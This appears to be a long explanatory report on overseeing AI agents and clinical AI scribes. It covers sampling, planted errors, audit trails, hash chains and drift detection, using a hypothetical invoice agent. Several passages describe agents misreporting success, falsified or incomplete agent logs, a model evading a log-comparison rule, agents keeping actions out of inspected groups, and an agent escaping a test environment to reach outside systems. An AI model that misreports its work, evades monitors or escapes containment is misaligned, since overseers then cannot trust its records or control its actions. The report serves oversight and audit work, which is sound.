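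The standard for what counts as an error affects the error rate even more. Fox and colleagues had the same model review a fifth of the notes again with a more lenient instruction. It confirmed 79% of the possible errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of these notes contained an error. The invoice company would face the same problem if its clerks disagreed about whether it is wrong to file a delivery charge under general supplies. It should settle such questions in writing before it counts errors.

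Physicians who judge their own drafts also find many errors. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), physicians at the University of California, Davis, assessed 356 notes during a two-month pilot. They reported omissions in 18% of the notes, invented information in 11.5%, and an error that could cause serious harm in 5.3%. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, although their method was very different.

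Error rates look much lower when counted per sentence. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from AI notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. But if each note has forty sentences and the errors are independent, about 45% of notes would contain at least one sentence with invented content.

### Why a missing fact is hard to see

*For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and medicine, says omissions may be particularly difficult to identify because the clinician has to remember what is missing without any prompt from the page. If a scribe invents a drug instead of leaving one out, the clinician can see its name and wonder where it came from.

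AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often AI reviewers scored the faulty note lower than the correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

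Rewording the instructions did not help much. The model did better when it listed every fact the conversation established, then looked for each one in the note. The most sensitive version flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. It tended to miss an omission if the same fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

This weakness makes some reassuring results harder to trust. The Wisconsin researchers had a language model grade 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, a score meant to reflect major omissions. If their model shared the weakness Fox and colleagues found, notes with missing facts could also have scored well.

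Whether people find omissions harder to catch than other errors is less clear. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors who reviewed the drafts caught omissions about as often as factual errors. But they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, and a summary by epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. These doctors could compare each reply with the patient's message, whereas a clinician signing a note usually has only memory to compare it with.

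At the invoice company, an omission might be a bill that the agent didn't enter in the ledger or a credit that it didn't deduct. A clerk who checks only the day's 200 bookings won't find a 201st bill that was never entered. To find it, the clerk has to start from the suppliers' emails or monthly statements and look for each item in the ledger, much as the better AI reviewer starts from a list of facts.

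### Do clinicians correct the drafts?

Human review can remove many errors. In research cited by *For the record*, review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A scribe's draft may be harder to correct than a transcript, because the scribe chooses what to include and how to phrase it.

Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit notes. Taylor and colleagues obtained editing data from the vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median note and made no changes to 14.9% of notes. The average share of words changed by individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

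These figures don't show which physicians checked carefully. Physicians in the same pilot found no fault with 68% of the drafts they assessed, so all the unedited notes could have been correct. A physician who rewrites most of a draft may be changing its style and still miss a wrong dose.

Much of the editing seems to concern length and style. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared drafts with final notes and found that clinicians mostly deleted and reorganised text, though a small group made very few changes.

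None of these studies tracked whether the same clinicians edited less as they gained experience. Even if they had, a decline could mean that the scribe had improved, that clinicians had learned to speak in a way it handles well, or that they had stopped reading the drafts. To tell these apart, a hospital would need to know how many errors the drafts contained and how many remained after clinicians signed them. Taylor and colleagues recommend monitoring the share of notes that go unedited. This is easy to measure, and a change might at least prompt someone to investigate.

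Regulators already rely on this review. In Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not classed as a medical device, and Fox and colleagues point out that this classification depends on the review taking place. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* argues that being responsible for a note doesn't by itself give the clinician effective control over its errors.

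### How many checks it takes to find a fault

The invoice company can't afford to check every action, so it might check a random sample. Let *p* be the share of actions that are faulty. The chance that one randomly chosen action is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one fault is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The agent gets one action in 1,000 wrong. If the clerk checks 100 actions, which takes 50 minutes, the chance of coming across an error is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The clerk would need to check about 3,000 actions to have a 95% chance of coming across one. At 100 a day, that takes 30 working days and costs $750.

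These figures assume the clerk recognises every fault. If the clerk recognises only a share *d* of them, *p* × *d* replaces *p* in the formula. When *d* is one half, the clerk needs about 6,000 checks, or sixty working days.

Scribes make errors so often that finding them by sampling is much easier. If 31.3% of notes contain an error, a reviewer who recognises every error needs to check only eight notes for a 95% chance of finding one. For the serious errors that physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported in 5.3% of notes, the reviewer needs to check about 55.

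By the same formula, a clean sample proves little when faults are rare. If the clerk checks 100 actions and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 errors a day, because even at that rate about one sample in twenty would be clean. In general, *n* clean checks rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3 ÷ *n*.

Sampling is better at detecting a sudden rise in the error rate. If the rate rose tenfold to 1%, the clerk would have a 63% chance of finding an error on the first day and a 95% chance within three days. But the clerk couldn't conclude from one error that the rate had risen, because one could also turn up at the old rate.

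A sample also misses most errors. The clerk's 100 checks cover 5% of the day's actions, so on average they will include only two of the month's 40 faults. A fraudulent payment has a one-in-twenty chance of being sampled on the day it happens, and sampling later days' actions won't find it.

The company could instead sample whole invoices. About one invoice in a hundred is faulty, so the clerk would need to check only about 300 for 95% confidence. But each takes five minutes instead of half a minute, so the total is still about 25 hours. The advantage is that the clerk can see whether the agent skipped a step.

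### Checking the riskiest work first

Sampling is more efficient if the company knows where faults are likely. Suppose that bills from new suppliers, unusually large amounts and bills without a purchase order account for a tenth of the agent's actions but 80% of its faults. The fault rate in this group is then 0.8%, or one in 125.

| What the clerk checks | Chance of meeting a fault in 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
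|---|---|---|
| Random actions, recognising every fault | 9.5% | about 3,000 |
| Random actions, recognising half the faults | 4.9% | about 6,000 |
| Random actions after a tenfold rise in errors | 63% | about 300 |
| The riskiest tenth, recognising every fault | 55% | about 370 |

If the clerk checks only the risky group, the other 20% of faults, or eight a month, will go through unchecked. The company also won't find out if its idea of risk is wrong or out of date. For instance, an agent might start to misread bills from one long-standing supplier, and none of those bills would be in the group the clerk checks. A fraudster, or an agent that can predict what people inspect, could also deliberately keep its actions out of that group.

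The company can reduce this problem by keeping some checks random. If the clerk spends 80 checks a day on the risky group and 20 on everything else, the chance that a day's checks include a fault from the risky group drops only from 55% to 47%. The other 20 checks will usually find nothing, but if errors among the supposedly safe actions rose to 2%, those checks would have a one-in-three chance of including one each day. Random checks of actions the company's alert detector did not flag would also test whether it catches 95% of faults.

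A sample weighted towards risk can't be used directly to estimate the agent's overall error rate. Jarmak warns that each group has to count in proportion to its share of all the work. Here, the risky group makes up a tenth of the work and has an error rate of 0.8%, while the other nine tenths has a rate of about 0.02%, which gives 0.1% overall. A manager who averaged the clerk's 100 checks without this weighting would overestimate the error rate by a factor of six or seven.

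Fox and colleagues apply the same idea within a single note. They recommend that clinicians read most closely the parts where their study found the most important errors, including medicines, allergies and physical examinations. They also suggest checking that the note includes the diagnosis the clinician gave aloud and doesn't record a planned test as already done. They suspect that invented dates are easier to overlook because a precise date looks like a sign of care.

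### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The number of checks a company needs depends on *d*, the share of faults its reviewer recognises. The company can't measure *d* from ordinary work, because when the reviewer misses a fault, usually nobody knows it was there. A planted error is a fault that someone puts into the work on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it.

Airports have long used this method, known as threat image projection. The X-ray machine's software adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener then examines the bag's real image so that a fictional gun doesn't hide a real one. The added pictures also mean that screeners see threats more often, which may counter the low-prevalence effect. Authorities generally keep the exact catch rates confidential,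 since a low rate would be useful to smugglers.

The invoice company could copy a finished booking, change its account code or swap two digits, and add the copy to the clerk's review queue. The copy should exist only in the review software, with no connection to the ledger or the bank, so that nothing happens if the clerk approves it. The software should tell the clerk that the error was planted as soon as they respond, before they phone a supplier about a change of bank details that never happened. The company also needs a separate list of all the planted copies, so that someone can confirm each day that none has reached the real accounts.

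A hospital would need to be even more careful, because a wrong dose planted in a real patient's note could harm the patient if another doctor read it before the hospital removed it. Planting errors in copies of old notes would be safer, although clinicians might recognise a visit they had already written up. Checking a note about someone else's patient is a different task, because the reviewer has no memory of the visit.

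Planted errors can help correct the fault count from ordinary sampling. Suppose the clerk finds seven real faults in 10,000 random checks and catches 70% of the planted errors. If the planted errors are as hard to catch as real faults, the sample probably contained about ten real faults, or one in 1,000.

The company needs many plants for a reliable measurement. If the clerk catches 14 out of 20, the catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%, but 100 plants would take five months at one per working day. Anthropic's study of approval prompts avoided this delay by testing more than a thousand people with a planted command once each, so it measured the group but could not identify which individuals were careful.

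The result also depends on which errors are planted. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did far better on some defects than on others, and a clerk might likewise catch nearly every swapped digit but miss most wrong account codes. The company should use real faults from its own records where it can and report the catch rate for each type separately. It should also occasionally plant signs of misbehaviour, such as a bill split in two to get under a payment limit, since the clerk may never have seen a real one.

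Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors, which they call canaries, to test the people who oversee AI agents. A missed canary could prompt a break, a change of reviewer or retraining. They would also test the agents, for example by asking one to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it admits that it can't. Software could also detect signs that a reviewer's attention is fading, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.

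They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the results to judge staff. People might then concentrate on passing the test. A clerk who notices that planted bills always have round amounts could catch every one without getting better at finding real faults. Clerks might also assume that anything strange is a test and respond less urgently to a real fraud. The company can reduce both risks by varying the planted bills and requiring the same response to every suspicious bill until the software reveals whether it was planted.

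### Who should do the checking

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, mainly to prevent fatigue and overreliance. Rotation may also expose repeated faults. If a clerk wrongly believes that delivery charges belong under general supplies, they will approve the same mistake every week, but their replacement may notice it on the first day. Rotation helps less with one-off errors, because only one person sees each of them with or without rotation.

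For those errors, the company could have two people check the same work. If each independently catches 70% of the errors, together they catch 91%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because errors that are hard for one person to spot tend to be hard for the other.

Changing reviewers can make the agent's record look better or worse even if the agent hasn't changed. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine and agreed only modestly. If reported faults double in the month a new clerk starts reviewing, planted errors can help show whether the clerk is catching more faults or the agent is making more.

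Working without AI helps preserve the skill that checking requires. The clerk could enter five invoices a day by hand before seeing the agent's version, so that it can't influence the clerk's answers, and then compare the two. This takes 25 minutes a day. When the versions differ, either could be wrong, so someone has to check the original documents.

Role separation means that the person who reviews the work doesn't benefit if it passes. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many invoices the department closes each day loses money by stopping to question one. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and choosing reviewers who have no stake in the result. They offer rotation and role separation as proposals rather than tested remedies for overseeing agents.

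An independent checker is at a disadvantage when the person with a stake in the result also knows the most about the work. A clinician has a reason to sign notes quickly, because it means getting home earlier. But no other clinician was at the visit, so an independent reviewer would need a recording or transcript to find out what the note left out. A hospital could have the clinician keep signing every note and have a colleague compare a small random sample with the recordings. The invoice company could leave the daily checks to the clerk who knows the suppliers and ask someone outside the department to repeat ten of them a week using the original emails.

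## What an audit trail records and how far it can be trusted

Suppose the colleague who repeats ten bookings a week finds that the agent sent Harlow Freight's money to the wrong account. The bank can confirm where the money went, but the company also needs to know why it went there. The agent may have misread the invoice, relied on a wrong note in its memory or followed a fraudster's instruction. To find out, the company has to check the audit trail, which is a lasting, ordered record of what the agent did, on whose authority, and with what inputs and results.

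### One entry in the log

The software that carries out the agent's tool calls can write an entry for each one. When the agent schedules the payment to Harlow Freight, the ninth of its ten actions on that invoice, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:17 |
| Run and parent step | Run 8817, step 9, follows from step 8 |
| Triggering event | Email from Harlow Freight with invoice 2291 |
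| Acting on behalf of | Accounts department, under the finance director |
| Agent | Invoice agent, using its own bank login |
| Model and instructions | Exact model version, instructions version 14, memory as of 2 December |
| Tool | Schedule payment |
| Arguments | Harlow Freight, $4,120, account ending 7731, pay on 4 December |
| Result | Bank accepted, reference PX-88213 |
| Permission relied on | Rule 6: pay listed suppliers up to $5,000 |
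| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until noon on 4 December |

A tool call's arguments determine what it does. Without them, the entry would show that the agent scheduled a payment at 10:42, but not who received it. Some proposed standards leave them out. A draft on AI agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that these include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

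The version fields help when behaviour changes. If wrong bookings start the day after version 14 of the instructions took effect, the company knows where to look first. The permission field records a particular rule rather than just "approved", so an investigator can check whether the payment fitted that rule and whether account 7731 was on the supplier list that morning.

The last field shows whoever finds the fault how long they have to reverse it. A tool call doesn't contain this information, so the company has to work it out for each tool in advance.

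### How entries form a trace

Each entry records its parent step, so software can arrange a run's entries into a tree, called a trace. If the invoice agent hands a foreign-currency bill to a second agent, the second agent's entries record the handover as their parent and appear as a branch.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides a common format for traces. Each entry, called a span, has a start time, an end time, a trace identifier and the identifier of its parent span. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for the model requested, the model that produced the response, the amount of input and output text, the tool's name and any error.

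The 2025 versions of these conventions made it optional to record prompts, tool arguments and results, because they can be large and sensitive. A company that kept the defaults might know that a payment call took 300 milliseconds but not who received the money. The conventions also had no dedicated fields for the authority behind an action, the permission it relied on or whether anyone could undo it, so the company would have to add its own.

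Other standards are still in progress. According to Zhao, an international standard for AI system logging reached its final draft in August 2026. A draft documentation template from NIST, the US standards institute, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems, including their approval steps, to later work.

A trace usually covers one run, which is a problem for agents with memory. If an agent saved a note with the wrong account number three weeks ago, the trace of today's payment shows only that it read the note. An investigator needs a link from the note to the run that created it.

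### Identifying the agent

Many current proposals go back to *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. The paper examines three ways to increase visibility: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier marks an output or request as coming from an agent. When the invoice agent contacts the bank, for example, a line in the request could mark the sender as an agent, and the bank could refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards. The identifier might identify a particular agent or only show that some agent was involved. It could also come with an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. A regulator investigating a scam could then trace a transaction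 to the company that runs the agent.

Chan and colleagues suggested that both the company running an agent and the providers of its tools could keep logs. They also noted that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running, so its logs may have to outlast it. They discussed the benefits and risks of these measures but did not call for adopting them immediately.

Later work has taken up the idea, but adoption has been slower. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, called visibility a priority for developers and regulators and found it still limited. The IETF draft that Zhao discusses builds on OAuth, a widely used system for granting one program limited access to another. A separate server issues each permission as a grant that other systems can verify. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues for Australia's AI Safety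 Institute, still lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that its proposed controls depend on.

The invoice company can solve part of the problem by giving the agent its own login. If the agent and the clerk shared one, the bank's records would show a payment from that login but not which of them had made it.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An audit trail is little use in a dispute if someone could have edited it. The logging software can make edits detectable with a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, but changing a single digit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

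In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), *e*(*i*))

Here *e*(*i*) is the entry at position *i*, and *h*(*i*) is the hash stored with it.

Suppose someone changes the account number in entry 500. The altered entry no longer matches *h*(500). If they replace *h*(500) as well, entry 501 fails the check, because the software used the old *h*(500) to calculate *h*(501). To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every later hash.

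Someone who controls the whole log can easily rewrite it and recalculate the hashes. The invoice agent writes about 500,000 entries a year, and an ordinary computer could recalculate their hashes in seconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for agents, states that a complete rewrite can be detected only by comparing the log with a hash stored elsewhere.

A chain also doesn't reveal whether its latest entries have been deleted. If someone deletes the last forty, the rest still pass every check, because no entry refers to the ones after it. The company can make such deletions detectable by sending the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening. The accountant can later check that the log still contains that hash in the right place, which would reveal any change to the entries up to that point. Entries added since the previous evening would remain unprotected. *A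 Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the organisation still requires outsiders to trust that organisation.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

To check a single entry against the accountant's hash, someone would have to recalculate the chain from that entry onwards and see the entries in between. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. With 20 rounds of pairing, a tree can hold 2^20 (about 1.05 million) entries, roughly two years of the invoice agent's work.

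Suppose the company has given the accountant the root and now wants to prove that the Harlow Freight payment is in the log. It sends the entry and 20 other hashes, one for each round of pairing. The accountant hashes the entry, hashes the result together with the first of the 20, and repeats this with each of the others in order. If the final result matches the root, the entry was in the log when the company calculated the root. The 20 hashes take up only 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long, and they don't reveal what the company paid anyone else.

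Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design by Crosby and Wallach that needs 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. The techniques are well established outside AI. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents, and Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees for public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites.

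### What an unaltered log can leave out

Hash chains and Merkle trees reveal later changes to a log, but they can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it or that every action was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem with a coding agent called aider. They added a hash chain to its log and then made the software around the model write false records. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The logs from all 28 runs passed the hash chain check.

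Records can also lose information without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the software rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had left out rejected replies in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined had a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

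Careful reading does not reliably expose the gaps. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked readers whether each copy was genuine. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

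Zhao proves that stronger seals can't solve this. Suppose the company claims that a manager approved every payment the agent made in March. In one history, the agent made two payments, both with approval. In another, it also made a third payment without approval and left it out of the log. The log and its hashes are identical in both histories, so a person who reads only the log can't tell whether the claim is true.

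Such a claim is easier to disprove than to support. One payment without an approval disproves it, provided the list of approvals is complete. To support it, the company needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved payment, such as a full list of payments that neither the agent nor its operators could alter. Zhao recommends specifying, before anyone opens the logs, the exact policy, the period, the records needed, who writes them and how to decide. A lost record would then lead to a verdict of "undecidable" rather than an argument about what its absence means.

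### A second record from outside

Dai and colleagues tested a second record, kept by a separate program outside the agent's software. It logged all traffic to and from the model, the programs the agent ran, and the files it changed. They then compared this record with the agent's own log. Entries missing from the agent's log were omissions, while those that appeared only there were invented or changed.

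With the comparison rules fixed in advance, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5 and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. In a harder test, the agent's software gave the model the same false result that it wrote in the log, so the model traffic also contained the false result. The alteration was still detectable from the outside record in all 11 relevant runs, because that record separately included the test program's failure.

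A model that knew the rules got 35 inventions past the first version of the method by reusing genuine sentences from the same record. The researchers then changed the rule to prevent this. Someone who controls the outside record could also rewrite it. The researchers ruled this out for one set of runs by comparing 708 model calls with the model provider's own copies, all of which matched.

The invoice company's bank statement is already an outside record of its payments. The clerk can check the agent's log against it, as accountants routinely do with a company's books. This would reveal any payments missing from the log and any logged payments that never left the bank. The statement doesn't show which account code the agent chose, but the accounting software could record each booking separately, where the agent can't edit it.

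Approvals also need a record kept outside the agent. In an example Zhao constructed, an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's software records the click, but the server that issues permissions has no grant for that recipient and document. The firm's policy required a grant, so the email broke the policy whatever the user intended. The invoice company could have the bank record each approval with its amount and account number. Even then, the record would show that someone approved the payment using the clerk's login, but not that the clerk had read the details.

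### What the agent says it did

Agent logs contain both tool results and the agent's own statements, and the statements need more checking. The reference PX-88213 came from the bank. But if the agent writes that it checked the account number against the supplier list, the model generated that sentence, and it can do so without making the check. An investigator should look for the tool call that opened the supplier list.

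Agents sometimes misreport success. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark of agents for industrial maintenance, used an automated analysis to examine 881 runs and found 122 cases in which the agent overstated what it had completed. If each case came from a different run, that is about one run in seven. Newer models may behave differently, and the analysis could have misjudged some cases.

Readers also find it hard to tell the agent's own words from other evidence. The three models that read records for Dai and colleagues had to quote their evidence and mark which quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words. They overestimated the share of such quotations by 18 to 55 percentage points, and 4% to 15% of all their quotations did not appear in the material.

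Some logs include the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what frontier models are doing, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

### Can anyone find the faulty step?

Someone still has to interpret a log, even if it is complete and accurate. Researchers test how well people and models do this by giving them the trace of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure.

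*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs with a median length of 145 steps. The step that caused the failure typically came 48 steps before the end. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly room price for the cost of two nights, and later checks corrected a different error in the budget but kept the wrong price. The best method found the exact step that caused the failure in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%. It used DeepSeek V4 Flash to summarise the trace, pick out suspicious steps, and check whether each error began at that step or in an earlier instruction.

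People disagree about these traces as well. When two of the benchmark's annotators independently examined the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of their answers were more than 20 steps apart. Part of the difficulty is deciding which of several mistakes was decisive. Annotators for *CUADebug* (2026) agreed on the exact step 85.8% of the time, but they could see a model's suggestion before answering. They may have agreed more often because the suggestion helped them find the fault or because they deferred to it.

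Stronger models also struggle with long traces. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that models often settle on a plausible explanation before they have read all the evidence. The researchers prompted models to challenge their answer and look at parts of the trace they had not yet read. This raised Opus 4.8's score for classifying the fault in 50 very long traces from 0.471 to 0.608 out of 1. On short traces, where the models had already read nearly everything, the same prompting made them abandon correct answers.

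The table shows the best results from several recent benchmarks. The last one comes from *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). The benchmarks score answers differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Benchmark | Typical trace | Model | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongRCA Bench | 145 steps | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | Zhang and colleagues |
| TELBench | 39,000 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 24% | Raj and colleagues |
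| AgentRx | 7,200 tokens | Opus 4.8 | 41% | Raj and colleagues |
| Who&When, automatically generated teams | 2,400 tokens | GPT-5.5 | 52% | Raj and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, text-game agent | 30 steps | GPT-4.1 | 59% | Xu and Gao |

In *ReCast* (2026), the newer GPT-5.6 Luna found the exact step in 16% to 32% of runs, depending on the set of traces, when it read the traces one step at a time.

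Much higher scores are suspect because they can come from marks left in the text when researchers insert errors into agents' runs, as they did to build Who&When Pro. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps in two sets of traces, even though it looked at each step in isolation and could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. Language models trained on one of those sets scored almost perfectly, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content and always choose the first, middle or last step.

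Real investigations can be far larger than these tests. Raj and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators analysed more than 70,000 messages and files, and each time they went back through the record, they found evidence they had missed before.

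The invoice agent's ten-step runs are closer in length to the short traces, on which models do better, and a person can read one in a few minutes. But if a note from an earlier run caused the problem, the investigator may have to search thousands of runs unless the log links the note to its origin.

Having a model read every trace could also be expensive. Raj and colleagues' method cost $3.43 per trace with Opus 4.8, on traces with a median length of 100,000 tokens. At that price, reading 200 runs a day would cost $686, compared with $500 for a clerk to check every action. Invoice traces should be much shorter and cheaper to read, and the company could have the model read only the runs that someone has questioned.

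The company would also benefit from recording what each investigation found. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotrace* that the usual tools for recording traces have no structured way to label faults. Two models that used the paper's labelling tool on the same traces agreed 91% of the time, although both could be wrong where they agreed.

### Storage, privacy and secrets

Storage is a minor cost for the invoice company. The long records in Raj and colleagues' collection have a median size of about one megabyte. If every invoice run produced a record that large, the agent would generate 50 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Dai and colleagues' outside record took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs it checked, so adding one at the same ratio would bring the total to about 190 gigabytes.

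Privacy is a bigger concern. Chan and colleagues warn that when agents do much of a person's work, information about the agent amounts to information about the person. The invoice log contains suppliers' bank details, sole traders' home addresses and a record of what the clerk approved and when. Chan and colleagues suggest giving each reader only as many records, and as much detail, as they need. For example, a manager might see monthly totals, while an investigator gets the full entries for one disputed payment.

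Logs can capture secrets too. If the agent passes a password as an argument, the log stores it, and anyone who can read the log can use it. Software should insert passwords after the model has written the tool call and remove them before it writes the log entry. Deleting them later may not be enough, because copies may already have reached a backup or an outside logging service.

Deleting an entry from a hash chain looks like tampering, so the log in aiAuthZ puts only a hash of the sensitive content in the chain and stores the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, the software erases the content and the chain remains valid. But someone can recover short, predictable content from its hash. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match. To prevent this, the software can add a long random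 value to the content before hashing it, and erase that value along with the content.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's rules on logging and human oversight apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as choosing between job applicants or assessing a person's credit, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only processes supplier invoices would not normally fall into either group, but one that screens job applicants generally would.

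Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

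Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations doesn't prove that overseers understood the system's limits or were aware of this bias.

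The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

Zhao also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about a system. A company could meet the logging requirement with a record that only the agent's own software writes and still be unable to show that a person approved every rejection of a job applicant.

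Six months can also be too short for problems that go unnoticed for longer. Suppose the invoice company adopts the same minimum, and in January its agent starts booking delivery charges under general supplies. If an accountant notices in September, the company has already deleted the entries from before March, including the ones that would show when the change began.

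## Detecting drift from an agent's records

The invoice company could have caught the misfiled delivery charges in January if someone had counted each week how many bills the agent booked to each account. Bookings to general supplies would have jumped and bookings to freight would have dropped. Software can do this counting, and nobody has to review individual bookings to see the change. But the company first has to decide what to count, what to compare it with, and how big a difference should raise an alarm.

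### Why an agent's behaviour changes

An agent can start to behave differently even if its owner has changed nothing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that drift can come from the agent's prompts, model, document retrieval system, tools or refusal policy, or from user feedback.

The provider might replace the model, change a setting such as how long it reasons before answering, or introduce a server fault.

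The agent's memory changes as it works. After one query about Harlow Freight turns out to be unnecessary, the agent might note that this supplier's bills never need checking and stop asking about them. *DriftGuard* (2026) measures this kind of drift by comparing paired runs. It checks whether the agent picks a different tool, fills in different arguments or arranges its calls differently, and then whether the change affects security or the result of the task.

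Tools and data formats change too. Suppose an update to the accounting software makes the "amount" field include tax. The agent's calls still succeed, so the log shows no errors, but the agent now compares amounts that include tax with purchase orders that exclude it.

A changed workload can look like drift. If the company takes on foreign suppliers whose bills are harder to read, the agent will make more errors even though it treats each kind of bill exactly as before.

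Finally, agents that can read each other's work may copy it, including the parts that break the rules.

### Faults that the provider's tests missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of Anthropic's Claude models. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's account, gives these dates:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers meant for much longer inputs | From 4 September |
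| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25–26 August | The model sometimes lost its most likely next word | 4–12 September |

The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Conversations that had reached a wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

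Users noticed the problem before Anthropic's tests detected it. They began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but the company did not immediately connect the spike with that day's traffic change.

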